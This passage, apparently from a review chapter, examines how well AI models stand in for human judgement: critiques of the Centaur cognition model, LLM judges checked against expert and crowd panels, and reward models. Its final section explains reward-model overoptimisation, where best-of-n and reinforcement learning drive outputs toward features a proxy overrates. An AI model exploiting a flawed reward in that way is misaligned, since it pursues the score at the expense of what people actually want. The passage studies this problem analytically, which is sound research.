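Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed the text in three ways. In one version, they deleted the instructions but kept the report of each trial. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever came before or after. In the third, they deleted everything except the sequence of choices.

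Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks when given no instructions or the false ones. It did not switch to answering J, as a model following the false instructions would have. When given only the choices, it beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

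The three versions don't support that conclusion equally. A person who read the trial reports without the instructions could often work out the task, because the reports still describe what the participant saw and won. The instruction to answer J is also a poor test of understanding. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the text shows the participant ignoring that instruction, so a sensible reader would expect them to keep ignoring it.

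The version with only the choices is more informative, since no reader could recover the task from a string of letters. It shows that patterns in past responses can be enough to beat a cognitive model given the full details of the task. But on every task, Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so the result doesn't show that it relies only on those patterns.

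### A wider test of the shortcut

Four tasks chosen because Centaur did best on them may not be typical. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments, using eight of the models. They measured how much of a model's improvement over guessing survived. If L is the score with the full text, L′ the score with the reduced text and k the number of options, the share retained is

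R = (ln k − L′)/(ln k − L).

R is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it falls to the level of guessing.

| What the model could read | Average R |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague words in place of what participants saw and won | −0.12 |
| Past choices and a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions made the models' predictions only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding had found. But replacing details with phrases such as "some points" or "a shape" left the models no better than guessing. Xie and Zhu had found that models could predict successfully from past choices alone, but this did not hold on average across the 27 experiments. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither the choices nor the recurring format of the trials is enough to explain the models' predictions.

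This is strong evidence against the claim that such models use only past choices. It is less useful for estimating how much they rely on past choices, because the average scores are below zero. A model that only lacked information could score 0 by giving every option the same probability. Scoring lower requires confident predictions that turn out wrong, so the strange texts probably caused wrong predictions as well as removing information. The models were also much smaller than Centaur, the largest having 14 billion parameters, although the training method was nearly the same.

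Another of their tests shuffled the earlier trials. In an experiment where people pick the odd one out of three objects, the order of the trials carries no information, and shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions. Shuffling did change them in an experiment where each offer depended on the participant's last answer. So the models had learned when order matters, at least in these two cases.

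The developers of Centaur do not appear to have published a direct reply to the critics. The closest thing to one is a passage in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, a later paper on a larger collection of experiments called Psych-201. In it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report that Centaur predicted people better than its base model did on new tasks from this collection, with an average effect size of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10), and they take this as a sign of substantial generalisation. The result answers the suspicion that Centaur works only on the experiments in its training data, but it doesn't show which information Centaur uses, since a habit such as repeating one's last choice would also carry over to many new experiments.

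### Behaving like a participant

Predicting a person's next choice from their real history is easier than generating a whole session. Suppose the better slot machine becomes the worse one halfway through a game. Most people notice after several trials and switch. The rule that favours repetition will mispredict the switch, but it will soon be right again because the participant's new choices appear in its input. When the rule generates the whole session, its input contains only its own earlier choices, so it may keep choosing the worse machine for a long time.

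Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play this game by itself. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 trials. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it didn't switch at all. Llama switched more clearly, even though Centaur had the better prediction score. The comparison data came from a standard learning model, not people, but a player that never reacts to the change is unlike most people.

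The next experiment, the horizon task, was in Centaur's training data. After four forced choices between two machines, participants get either one free choice or six. People try the machine they know less about more often when they have six, because they can use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a cognitive model did, but when it played the task itself, it did not try the less familiar machine more often with six choices than with one.

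This appears to contradict the original paper, in which Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored about as much as people in the same task and earned similar rewards (54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people). But the two teams measured different things, and a model can match people's total rewards while making different choices. Binz's team compared the spread of total rewards and of an exploration parameter, whereas Namazova and colleagues compared how often players chose the better machine as the number of remaining choices changed.

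Centaur was not trained on the third experiment, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number without being told the rule, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. A cognitive model designed for the test predicted and imitated people's choices better than Centaur did.

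Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that the original tests were not severe, meaning a model could pass them without showing the effects psychologists care about most. They add that because Centaur lacks basic human limits, it behaves very implausibly after simple changes to an experiment or when given absurd instructions. A *Science* news article (2025) reported critics' complaints that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed.

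A very long list of digits is a good example of an unfamiliar combination, because each digit is familiar and Psych-101 includes a test of memory for digits. People forget most of such a list. A language model has the whole list in its input and can copy it, so what it learned from people's mistakes on shorter lists may not help it match their responses. Absurd instructions are weaker evidence, because people given the same instructions might also object or behave strangely. A fair comparison would need their responses.

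Bowers and colleagues also object that successful prediction isn't explanation. That matters to a psychologist looking for a theory, but for someone who only wants a substitute for participants, their complaint about the tests matters more. The model could still use most of what it learned in training on the tests with magic carpets and a third slot machine, whereas the card-sorting test and the long lists were more likely to expose a difference between the model and people.

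### What later models add

The 14 models that Oh and Gobet trained give the clearest evidence of performance beyond the training experiments. On held-out participants, the eight models they compared most closely scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and size made almost no difference. Even a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a reproduction of Centaur with enough added trainable parameters. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, the same eight models scored between 0.788 and 1.033, and larger ones did clearly better.

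A researcher who tested models only on held-out participants would therefore have seen little reason to use a larger one, and might have chosen a model that did much worse on new experiments. All 14 models trained on human choices beat the best model without that training on held-out participants, but only three did so on the new experiments.

Psych-201 is larger than Psych-101 and covers more kinds of experiment, with almost 26 million responses from about 208,000 people. Binz and colleagues used it mainly to compare ordinary language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. That training made models worse at predicting people's responses in nearly every comparison. The drop was small but grew across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5.

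*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related project that used 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. On studies excluded from training, the best model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than before fine-tuning, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. This supports training on human data to improve predictions for new studies, though a relative gain does not show how much error remains.

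The most favourable independent use of Centaur so far was to develop theories instead of predicting single choices, although some of Centaur's developers took part. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) ran 25 rounds in which AI agents proposed theories of how people choose between two products, tested them on Centaur's simulated choices and revised the losing theory. They then checked the final theories against ten experiments with real people. They measured error as the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a product.

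| Theory | Error on human data |
|---|---|
| Best theory found with Centaur | 0.021 |
| Second theory found with Centaur | 0.034 |
| Two theories found with human participants | 0.018 each |
| Choose by the most reliable rating that differs | 0.110 |
| Count which product wins on more ratings | 0.161 |

An error of 0.021 means missing the human share by roughly 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for the better of the two starting theories at the bottom of the table. The best Centaur theory did nearly as well as the theories found with human participants, which is impressive because those theories came from these same ten experiments. The starting theories were easy to beat, though, because neither uses the size of the difference between two ratings. The agents also already knew a great deal of psychology, so measuring how much Centaur contributed would require a run with another simulator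 in its place.

Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator can be useful here without being accurate, as long as its errors don't change which theory wins. They chose a task close to Centaur's training, which had included the same kind of choice with yes-or-no ratings instead of numbers. Participants received no feedback and each trial was independent, which avoided the conditions that had given Centaur trouble in the slot-machine games. The researchers recommend switching to human participants when experiments move further from the training data.

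### Whether any method could learn all human behaviour

Larger collections of experiments may keep improving such models, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that no amount of data can remove one limit. They claim to have proved mathematically that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time required becomes impractically long as the situations become more complex.

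In the thought experiment, an engineer can draw as many examples as time allows, each pairing a situation with what people might do in it. The engineer must find a program of limited length whose behaviour is human-like more often than random behaviour would be. The margin can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as situations get longer.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some efficient learning method always succeeds at this whenever a suitable program exists.
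2. Take a source of examples for which one of two things is true. Either a short program reproduces the behaviour perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance.
3. Run the learning method and try the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beats chance, the first case holds, and otherwise the second does.
4. Complexity theorists have shown that telling these cases apart is at least as hard as a huge class of problems called NP, which includes many scheduling and routing puzzles. The learning method would therefore give an efficient way to solve all of them.

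Computer scientists widely believe that no such way exists, even for algorithms that use random numbers, and the theorem assumes they are right. It also assumes that the method must work for every source of examples that a computer can sample efficiently. In step 2, the source can be artificial, with no connection to people.

Guerzhoy (2024) challenges that second assumption in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He points out that the same reasoning, if sound, would prove that a computer can't efficiently learn to classify photographs like those in ImageNet. Networks do learn this, because photographs and their labels have regularities rather than being arbitrary. Networks also have inductive biases, or built-in tendencies to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others, that suit many of those regularities.

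Human behaviour presumably has regularities too. To repair the proof, its defenders would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to say which sources of examples count, then show that learning remains intractable for those sources and for methods with particular biases. Guerzhoy's objection defeats the claim that the theorem rules out learning human behaviour in practice, but neither the objection nor the success of image classifiers establishes that human behaviour is easy to learn.

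The theorem implies very little about a particular model such as Centaur. It concerns how the difficulty of learning grows over all possible sources, so it can't be used to identify an experiment on which Centaur will fail or to quantify its errors. Centaur also predicts people better than chance in many experiments, including some it never saw. That is all the engineer had to achieve, so those experiments are evidently not among the hard cases. If its assumption about NP holds, the theorem does rule out an efficient method that is guaranteed to work whatever the behaviour is like. Anyone who promises that a model will match people on every new input therefore needs an argument about the structure of human behaviour, not just about the amount of training data.

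## Text judges checked against different groups of raters

A developer who wants to know whether an LLM judge scores texts as people do has to choose which people to compare it with. In the cases so far, researchers mostly changed the items and kept the same kind of rater. SummEval, the collection of machine-written news summaries described at the start, lets us compare different raters on the same items, because two panels rated the same 1,600 summaries and the published data list each panel's ratings separately.

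### One judge, two panels

The summaries come from 16 systems that each summarised the same 100 news articles. Narayanan had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, score every summary on the same four qualities as the human raters. He then correlated its scores with the three experts' average and, separately, with the five crowdworkers' average.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
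|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would think this judge fairly good if they had only the expert ratings, but worthless if they had only the crowd's. The poor result with the crowd isn't due to a flaw in the judge, since the experts predicted the crowd's averages no better than it did.

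The paper that introduced the collection, *SummEval* (2020), had already reported a correlation close to zero between the two panels, and presented this as a sign of how hard it is to get good ratings from crowdworkers. Narayanan warns against blaming the crowdworkers. They were screened native English speakers who earned about $12 an hour, and they agreed well with one another.

### What the ratings follow

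To find out what each panel responded to, Narayanan calculated variance shares. The variance share for system, written η², is the proportion of all the variation in the ratings that lies between the averages of the 16 systems. An invented example with two systems and two articles shows how two panels can be consistent and still have nothing in common:

| Summary | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| System A, article 1 | 4 | 4 |
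| System A, article 2 | 4 | 2 |
| System B, article 1 | 2 | 4 |
| System B, article 2 | 2 | 2 |

Here the experts' ratings vary only with the system, and the crowdworkers' ratings vary only with the article. The correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, even if all the raters within each group agree with one another.

The real shares are less extreme but follow the same pattern. The table gives the range over the four qualities.

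| Ratings | Share by system | Share by article |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.009 | 0.062 |
| Judge | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Crowd | 0.006–0.012 | 0.11–0.16 |

Random ratings score above zero because group averages always differ a little by chance. The crowd's ratings distinguish the 16 systems no better than random numbers would, so using them to pick the best summariser would amount to picking at random. The ratings do vary with the source article, and the summaries of some articles tend to be rated higher as a group than the summaries of others.

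The usual check on a panel, whether its average ratings are reliable, doesn't catch this. Both panels' averages for coherence are reliable, at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, but a panel can be consistent about the wrong quality. If five people asked to rate coherence all rate how interesting the story is, their average won't measure coherence. Correcting a judge's score for noise in the ratings, as in the speech-quality example, assumes that the noise-free average measures the intended quality.

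The article also accounts for only roughly 5% to 10% of the variation in the crowdworkers' average ratings, after the share expected by chance is subtracted. A reliability of 0.83 means that about 83% of that variation is consistent, so most of the agreement must concern individual summaries. Yet this agreement is almost unrelated to which system wrote the summaries, their length or the experts' opinion of their overall quality.

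A clerical error could produce this strange result. If someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right article, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another, and their ratings would still depend on the article but no longer on the system that wrote the summary. Nothing in Narayanan's paper points to such a mistake, but his checks couldn't rule it out. The published figures he reproduced measure agreement within a panel, which this mix-up wouldn't change.

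A more capable judge doesn't agree much better with the crowd. Narayanan ran six models from the same family, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. Their average correlation with the experts rose from 0.133 to 0.550, with a dip along the way, while their correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.019 and 0.053. The larger models mainly got better at telling the systems apart, as the share of variation in their scores that was between systems rose from 0.055 to 0.395. The crowd's average scores don't differ between systems, so this ability doesn't help a model match them. All six models date from 2024, but there is little reason to expect a current model to agree more with the crowd, since three human experts do no better.

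The study covers only one dataset, one family of models and one prompt, whose criteria differed from the instructions the human raters saw. The panels also followed different procedures. The experts had a second round in which they could see one another's scores, which raised their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level). Before that round they had agreed less than the crowdworkers, who reached 0.49. The gap between the panels may therefore come from expertise, the second round or something else about how the SummEval team collected the ratings.

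The test is hard to repeat on other datasets. Narayanan examined 13 that developers use to validate judges and found that only SummEval allows this comparison item by item, mostly because the others lack two identifiable panels rating the same texts. The nearest precedent he cites comes from machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently and some automatic metrics matched the professionals' rankings more closely.

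Although none of these summaries is an unfamiliar combination of inputs, they are relevant because people who apply a judge to new material often change the intended raters too. For instance, they may validate the judge against specialists and then use it to predict what ordinary readers will think. If the judge then fails on the new items, the cause could be the new material or the change of raters.

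### Responses that people dispute

Even raters on a single panel can disagree. To study this, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected unusually many ratings per item for *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 50 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as writing a metaphor about time, and chose 15 model-written responses to each. Twenty-five people rated every response from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. For the 56 language models, the score was how predictable the response was, given the request.

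The team measured disagreement by Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of raters who gave score i. It is 0 when all 25 people give the same score and 2.32 when they divide evenly among the five. On the responses with the highest entropy, the scores of all three kinds of model correlated much less with the human averages than they did on the full set. The same happened when the team removed responses with unusually high or low averages, leaving those that people considered about equally good. A further 12,500 judgements, in which people compared two responses directly, gave the same pattern.

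Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are poorly calibrated to people on such responses. But part of the drop occurs because correlation falls when responses are closer in quality, even if the judge is just as accurate. Suppose a judge's scores typically miss the true average by 0.6 points, whatever the response. If the quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the correlation is 0.71. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, the correlation is 0.32. Disputed responses have a similar effect because their average ratings tend to lie near the middle of the scale. The sample was also small, since the most disputed 2% of 750 responses is only 15. For judges that use the same scale as people, comparing the errors in points would show how much of the drop comes from less accurate judging.

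The lower figure may still be the one a user needs. A developer who wants a judge to choose between two competent answers can't rely on a correlation that depends on telling competent answers from terrible ones.

### When more than one answer is defensible

Raters may disagree with each other, and a single rater may also consider two answers reasonable. The comment "Nice work, genius" is toxic if it's sarcastic and friendly if it's sincere, and a rater who sees only those three words can't tell which it is. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks hide it by forcing the rater to choose one answer. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every answer the rater would accept.

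Forcing a choice can change which judge looks best. Imagine a batch of ambiguous comments and two judges:

| | Answers considered reasonable | Answer when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|
| People | toxic, not toxic | not toxic |
| Judge A | not toxic | not toxic |
| Judge B | toxic, not toxic | toxic |

With forced answers, Judge A agrees with people on every comment and Judge B on none. But Judge B agrees completely with their response sets, while Judge A misses that the comments could be toxic. A moderator who wants to remove anything that people could reasonably read as toxic needs Judge B, but would choose Judge A based on the standard test. Adding more items of the same kind would not expose this hidden divergence, because it would only make Judge A look better.

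An analyst also can't recover from forced answers which answers raters consider reasonable (their response sets). If half the raters say "toxic" and half say "not toxic", they may firmly disagree, or they may all think both answers are reasonable and have picked one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, an analyst can work out the response sets from forced answers only if the task includes an option for every case in which more than one answer seems reasonable, such as a "maybe" that raters must use when both answers do.

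Guerdan and colleagues then tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by the standard measures performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In a toxicity example with eight judges, Mistral Small best matched people's decisions about which comments to allow, but it ranked seventh when forced answers were used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by that method, although its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

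These results depend on an assumption about the human raters. The existing datasets contain only their forced answers, so the researchers simulated the response sets. They varied the probability that a rater who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had measured in the language models. For the fluency of news summaries, that probability ranged from 0.1 for one model to 0.53 for another. The experiments show how badly the standard method can go wrong, but not how often it does, because nobody collected real response sets for these tasks.

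Unfamiliar combinations are likely to have more than one defensible answer more often than ordinary items do. Someone who thinks of both hired actors and painted dummies, for example, could defend either answer to whether a fake crowd is a crowd. If people and a judge differ only in how they choose between those answers, they will seem to disagree about the phrase itself.

### Models that agree with one another

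Two studies from 2026 compare agreement among models with agreement among people. When human ratings are expensive or raters disagree, researchers may be tempted to ask several models instead and trust them if they agree.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, used 2,523 sets of sentences that people had highlighted in 120 web documents while reading for their own purposes. They asked 18 models from 11 developers to rank each document's sentences by importance, and kept the top fifth. When a reader had highlighted more than a fifth of a document's sentences, they kept a random selection of the reader's highlights equal to a fifth of the document.

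Some overlap is uninteresting, because both people and models favour early sentences. The researchers therefore estimated how much two sets would overlap if each sentence were swapped at random for one of similar position and length. If A and B are the two sets and b is the number of sentences in each, excess agreement is

(actual overlap of A and B − expected overlap)/b.

| Pair | Excess agreement |
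|---|---|
| Two readers | 0.040 |
| Two models, median of all 153 pairs | 0.093 |
| Two of the smallest models, median | 0.041 |
| Two leading models, median | 0.164 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.4 and a second run of itself | 0.272 |

In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model names 14. Two readers have about 4.1 of these in common, of which 0.6 is excess. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, have 8.7 in common, of which 2.8 is excess. The median pair of models has an excess of about 1.3 sentences.

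Newer models also agree more with readers. Excess agreement between a model and a reader rose from 0.013 for 2024 models to 0.037 for 2026 models, nearly the level between two readers. Over the same period, agreement between models rose from 0.056 to 0.178. The newer models in the sample were also larger and more often proprietary, so release date alone may not explain the trend. Four models released after the analysis were consistent with it, scoring between 0.029 and 0.042 against readers.

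A low score against a single reader is partly unavoidable because readers differ so much. A better comparison is with the combined choices of about six other readers, which scored 0.056 at predicting another reader's highlights. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.047, close to the practical limit. The striking result is how much the models have in common with each other that readers do not share.

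Two features of the design exaggerate that contrast. The models were told to rank sentences by importance, while the readers had no task, and people who follow a common instruction would presumably agree more. The method also kept each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe selected GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 5's sentences at random too, the gap between the two models' agreement and two readers' agreement fell by half, from 0.163 to 0.082. One of the two researchers also runs the highlighting service that supplied the data. The direction of the result held in 79 of the 90 documents with enough readers to compare.

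The human raters in the second study did receive instructions. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 assess whether a state had violated the right to freedom of expression in 22 recent cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then scored, from 1 to 5, how fully each assessment covered the steps of the court's reasoning.

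The judges agreed with one another more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). Each judge's rank correlation with the students' average was low, from 0.16 for Claude to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, because their ratings follow a pattern that models share rather than human judgement.

The students were less divided than the figure of 0.09 suggests. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but they gave nearly every assessment a high score, so most of that agreement counts as chance when alpha is calculated. The same lack of spread limits what a judge could achieve. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student, the formula gives 0.23 for the average of three and a noise ceiling of about 0.48, which is the highest correlation any predictor could be expected to reach. On that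 estimate, GPT-5.5 reached about two thirds of the ceiling and Claude about one third. The judges also agreed no better than the students on how concise the assessments were (0.08 against 0.11), and both groups ranked the three prompts given to GPT-5.4 in the same order. With 22 cases and three students, this is weak evidence that the judges were wrong, though it shows that they could agree with one another considerably more than they agreed with people.

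That possibility is enough to rule out agreement between judges as a test of them. Take three judges that answer yes-or-no questions about unfamiliar items, each of which differs from people on 20% of them:

| Judges' errors | All three agree | Their shared answer matches people |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 52% of items | 98% of the time |
| Identical | 100% of items | 80% of the time |

The judges with identical errors agree with each other far more often, but their agreement deserves less trust. Three judges that match people perfectly would also agree on every item, so someone who sees only the answers can't tell the two groups apart. Human ratings would distinguish them, but unfamiliar items don't have any yet.

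Measuring beforehand how often judges make the same errors on a benchmark doesn't solve this. Judges that all respond to the word "steals" instead of harm may share few errors on ordinary sentences, then all make the same error whenever a sentence has one without the other. Unanimity is therefore reassuring only if there is separate evidence that the judges fail in different ways.

### What judge users should report

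Recent guidance addresses several of these problems. The most detailed, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), lists 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge. Many cover routine details such as the exact model version, the prompt and the cost, but others would have exposed the problems above. Chehbouni and colleagues ask users to state who the evaluation is for, what the criteria leave out and whose values they embed. They also ask users to test the judge on both a random sample and difficult cases, including ones on which annotators disagree, and to break down the results instead of reporting only a total. They object to the common assumption that a judge validated in one study needs no new validation in another setting.

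*Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes questions about how evaluators recruited and paid their raters, who the raters were, how well they agreed and whom they fail to represent. For SummEval, this would mean naming the rater panel beside every correlation. Narayanan would add the share of variance due to whatever the benchmark is supposed to compare, which can be calculated from the existing ratings. Guerdan and colleagues recommend either telling raters what to do when two answers seem right or collecting response sets, in which raters mark every answer that seems right. When a dataset has only forced single answers, also collecting response sets for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in their experiments.

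Some users correct a judge's scores for its known errors. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and passes 62% of a new batch. The estimated share of good answers is (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 60%. But if the judge passes 40% of the bad answers in the new batch instead of 20%, the true share is only (0.62 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 44%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that users report the judge's error rates with confidence intervals and justify using one set of error rates for several models' outputs. Using one set for several kinds of input needs the same justification.

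All this reporting describes items that people have already rated. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes continuing to collect human ratings afterwards. The judge scores every item, people rate a subsample, and the final estimate combines the two. Kim also shows that a fixed number of human ratings is more useful when more of them go to the types of item where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. For a type of item that nobody has rated, the user doesn't yet know how well the judge predicts human ratings, so people have to rate some items of that type first.

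## Reward models scoring outputs unlike those people rated

Ordinary use of a reward model produces unfamiliar items, whereas in the cases so far researchers had to find or write them. A developer trains a reward model on human preferences to score another model's outputs, then uses the scores to select better outputs or to train the other model to produce them. As the scores rise, the outputs become less like the ones people rated.

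### From pairs of responses to scores

To collect training data, developers show raters a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. The reward model is usually a language model modified to produce a single number for each response. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench 2* (2025), the standard method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which Kilov's group also used to score answers to moral vignettes. The further one response scores above another, the more likely a rater is to prefer it. For each pair, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of this loss over all the pairs:

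loss = ln(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

Suppose the reward model gives 2 to the response that a rater chose and 1 to the one they rejected. It assigns the rater's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the loss. The loss covers only pairs that somebody has compared, so the score for any other response depends on how the model generalises.

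### Why high scores attract mistakes

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a reward model judges as people do, except that it gives a top score to the 1 response in 100 that has some feature people dislike.

| Responses to choose from | Chance that the winner has the overrated feature |
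|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A benchmark of randomly chosen responses would show the same high agreement in every row. Best-of-n has much the same effect as deliberately searching for responses on which the reward model and human raters disagree, although the developer only wants good responses. Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A once rare feature can then appear in most of the model's responses.

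### A gold model in place of people

Measuring this effect with people would require new ratings at every stage of optimisation, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, a six-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a language model's responses for a proxy's score, and scored those responses with the gold model instead of human raters.

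The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(p_new/p_old) over the new model's responses, where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and original models give a response. It is 0 if nothing has changed. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score, R:

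best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so best-of-16 has a KL divergence of about 1.84 and a d of about 1.35. The next table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

| n | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
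| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β), which is 2 with these constants. Choosing from 60,000 responses gives a worse result than choosing from 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. Distances for best-of-n and reinforcement learning are not comparable, because reinforcement learning moves the language model much further for the same improvement.

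Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus normally distributed noise with the same variance, a response that the proxy scored 4 points above average would on average be 2 points above average by the gold score. Optimisation would raise the gold score less than the proxy score, but more of it would still help. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to features that stop correlating with quality outside the training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. Length stops indicating quality in the same way that the word "steals" can stop indicating harm.

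Disagreement among raters can't explain the fall either, because the response with the higher gold-model score was always labeled as preferred. This makes the experiment unusually well controlled, but it leaves out a problem for real developers, whose raters may choose responses that only appear to be what they want. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, so they may have shared errors that people would have noticed.

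Bigger proxies had a smaller β and so held up better under optimisation. More training data helped too, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. As they raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which rises by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest proxies, ln M fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to M fitted far worse.

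Aouad and colleagues also derived this slow growth mathematically, assuming that each response's quality is independent of every other's. Under that assumption, comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset, which rules out the kind of generalisation people manage with "counterfeit scarf". Strikingly, real reward models followed the predicted curve closely even though they can generalise. The team has not yet tested the prediction with human preferences.

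Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits the results of such training when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score.

### Changing the prompt or the response

In an early direct test, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed the inputs to a reward model without any optimisation. For *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, they took English texts with pairs of summaries that people had compared, and machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

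| Text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy more than translating the prompts. Accuracy was no better when both were in the same foreign language, so the mismatch of languages was not the cause. The greater sensitivity to responses is a problem for optimisation, which changes the responses even if the prompts stay the same. The test is rough, because nobody rated the translated summaries and a poor translation could have made the better summary the worse one.

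LeVine and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by changing random words. When they changed a few words in the responses, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it was most overconfident on responses that were only slightly unfamiliar.

They then tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the reward model's scores alone, treating low scores as a sign of unfamiliarity. This worked moderately well on translations, but it would be a poor safeguard against over-optimisation, because an overrated response has a high score and would count as familiar.

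### Does a better benchmark score give better training?

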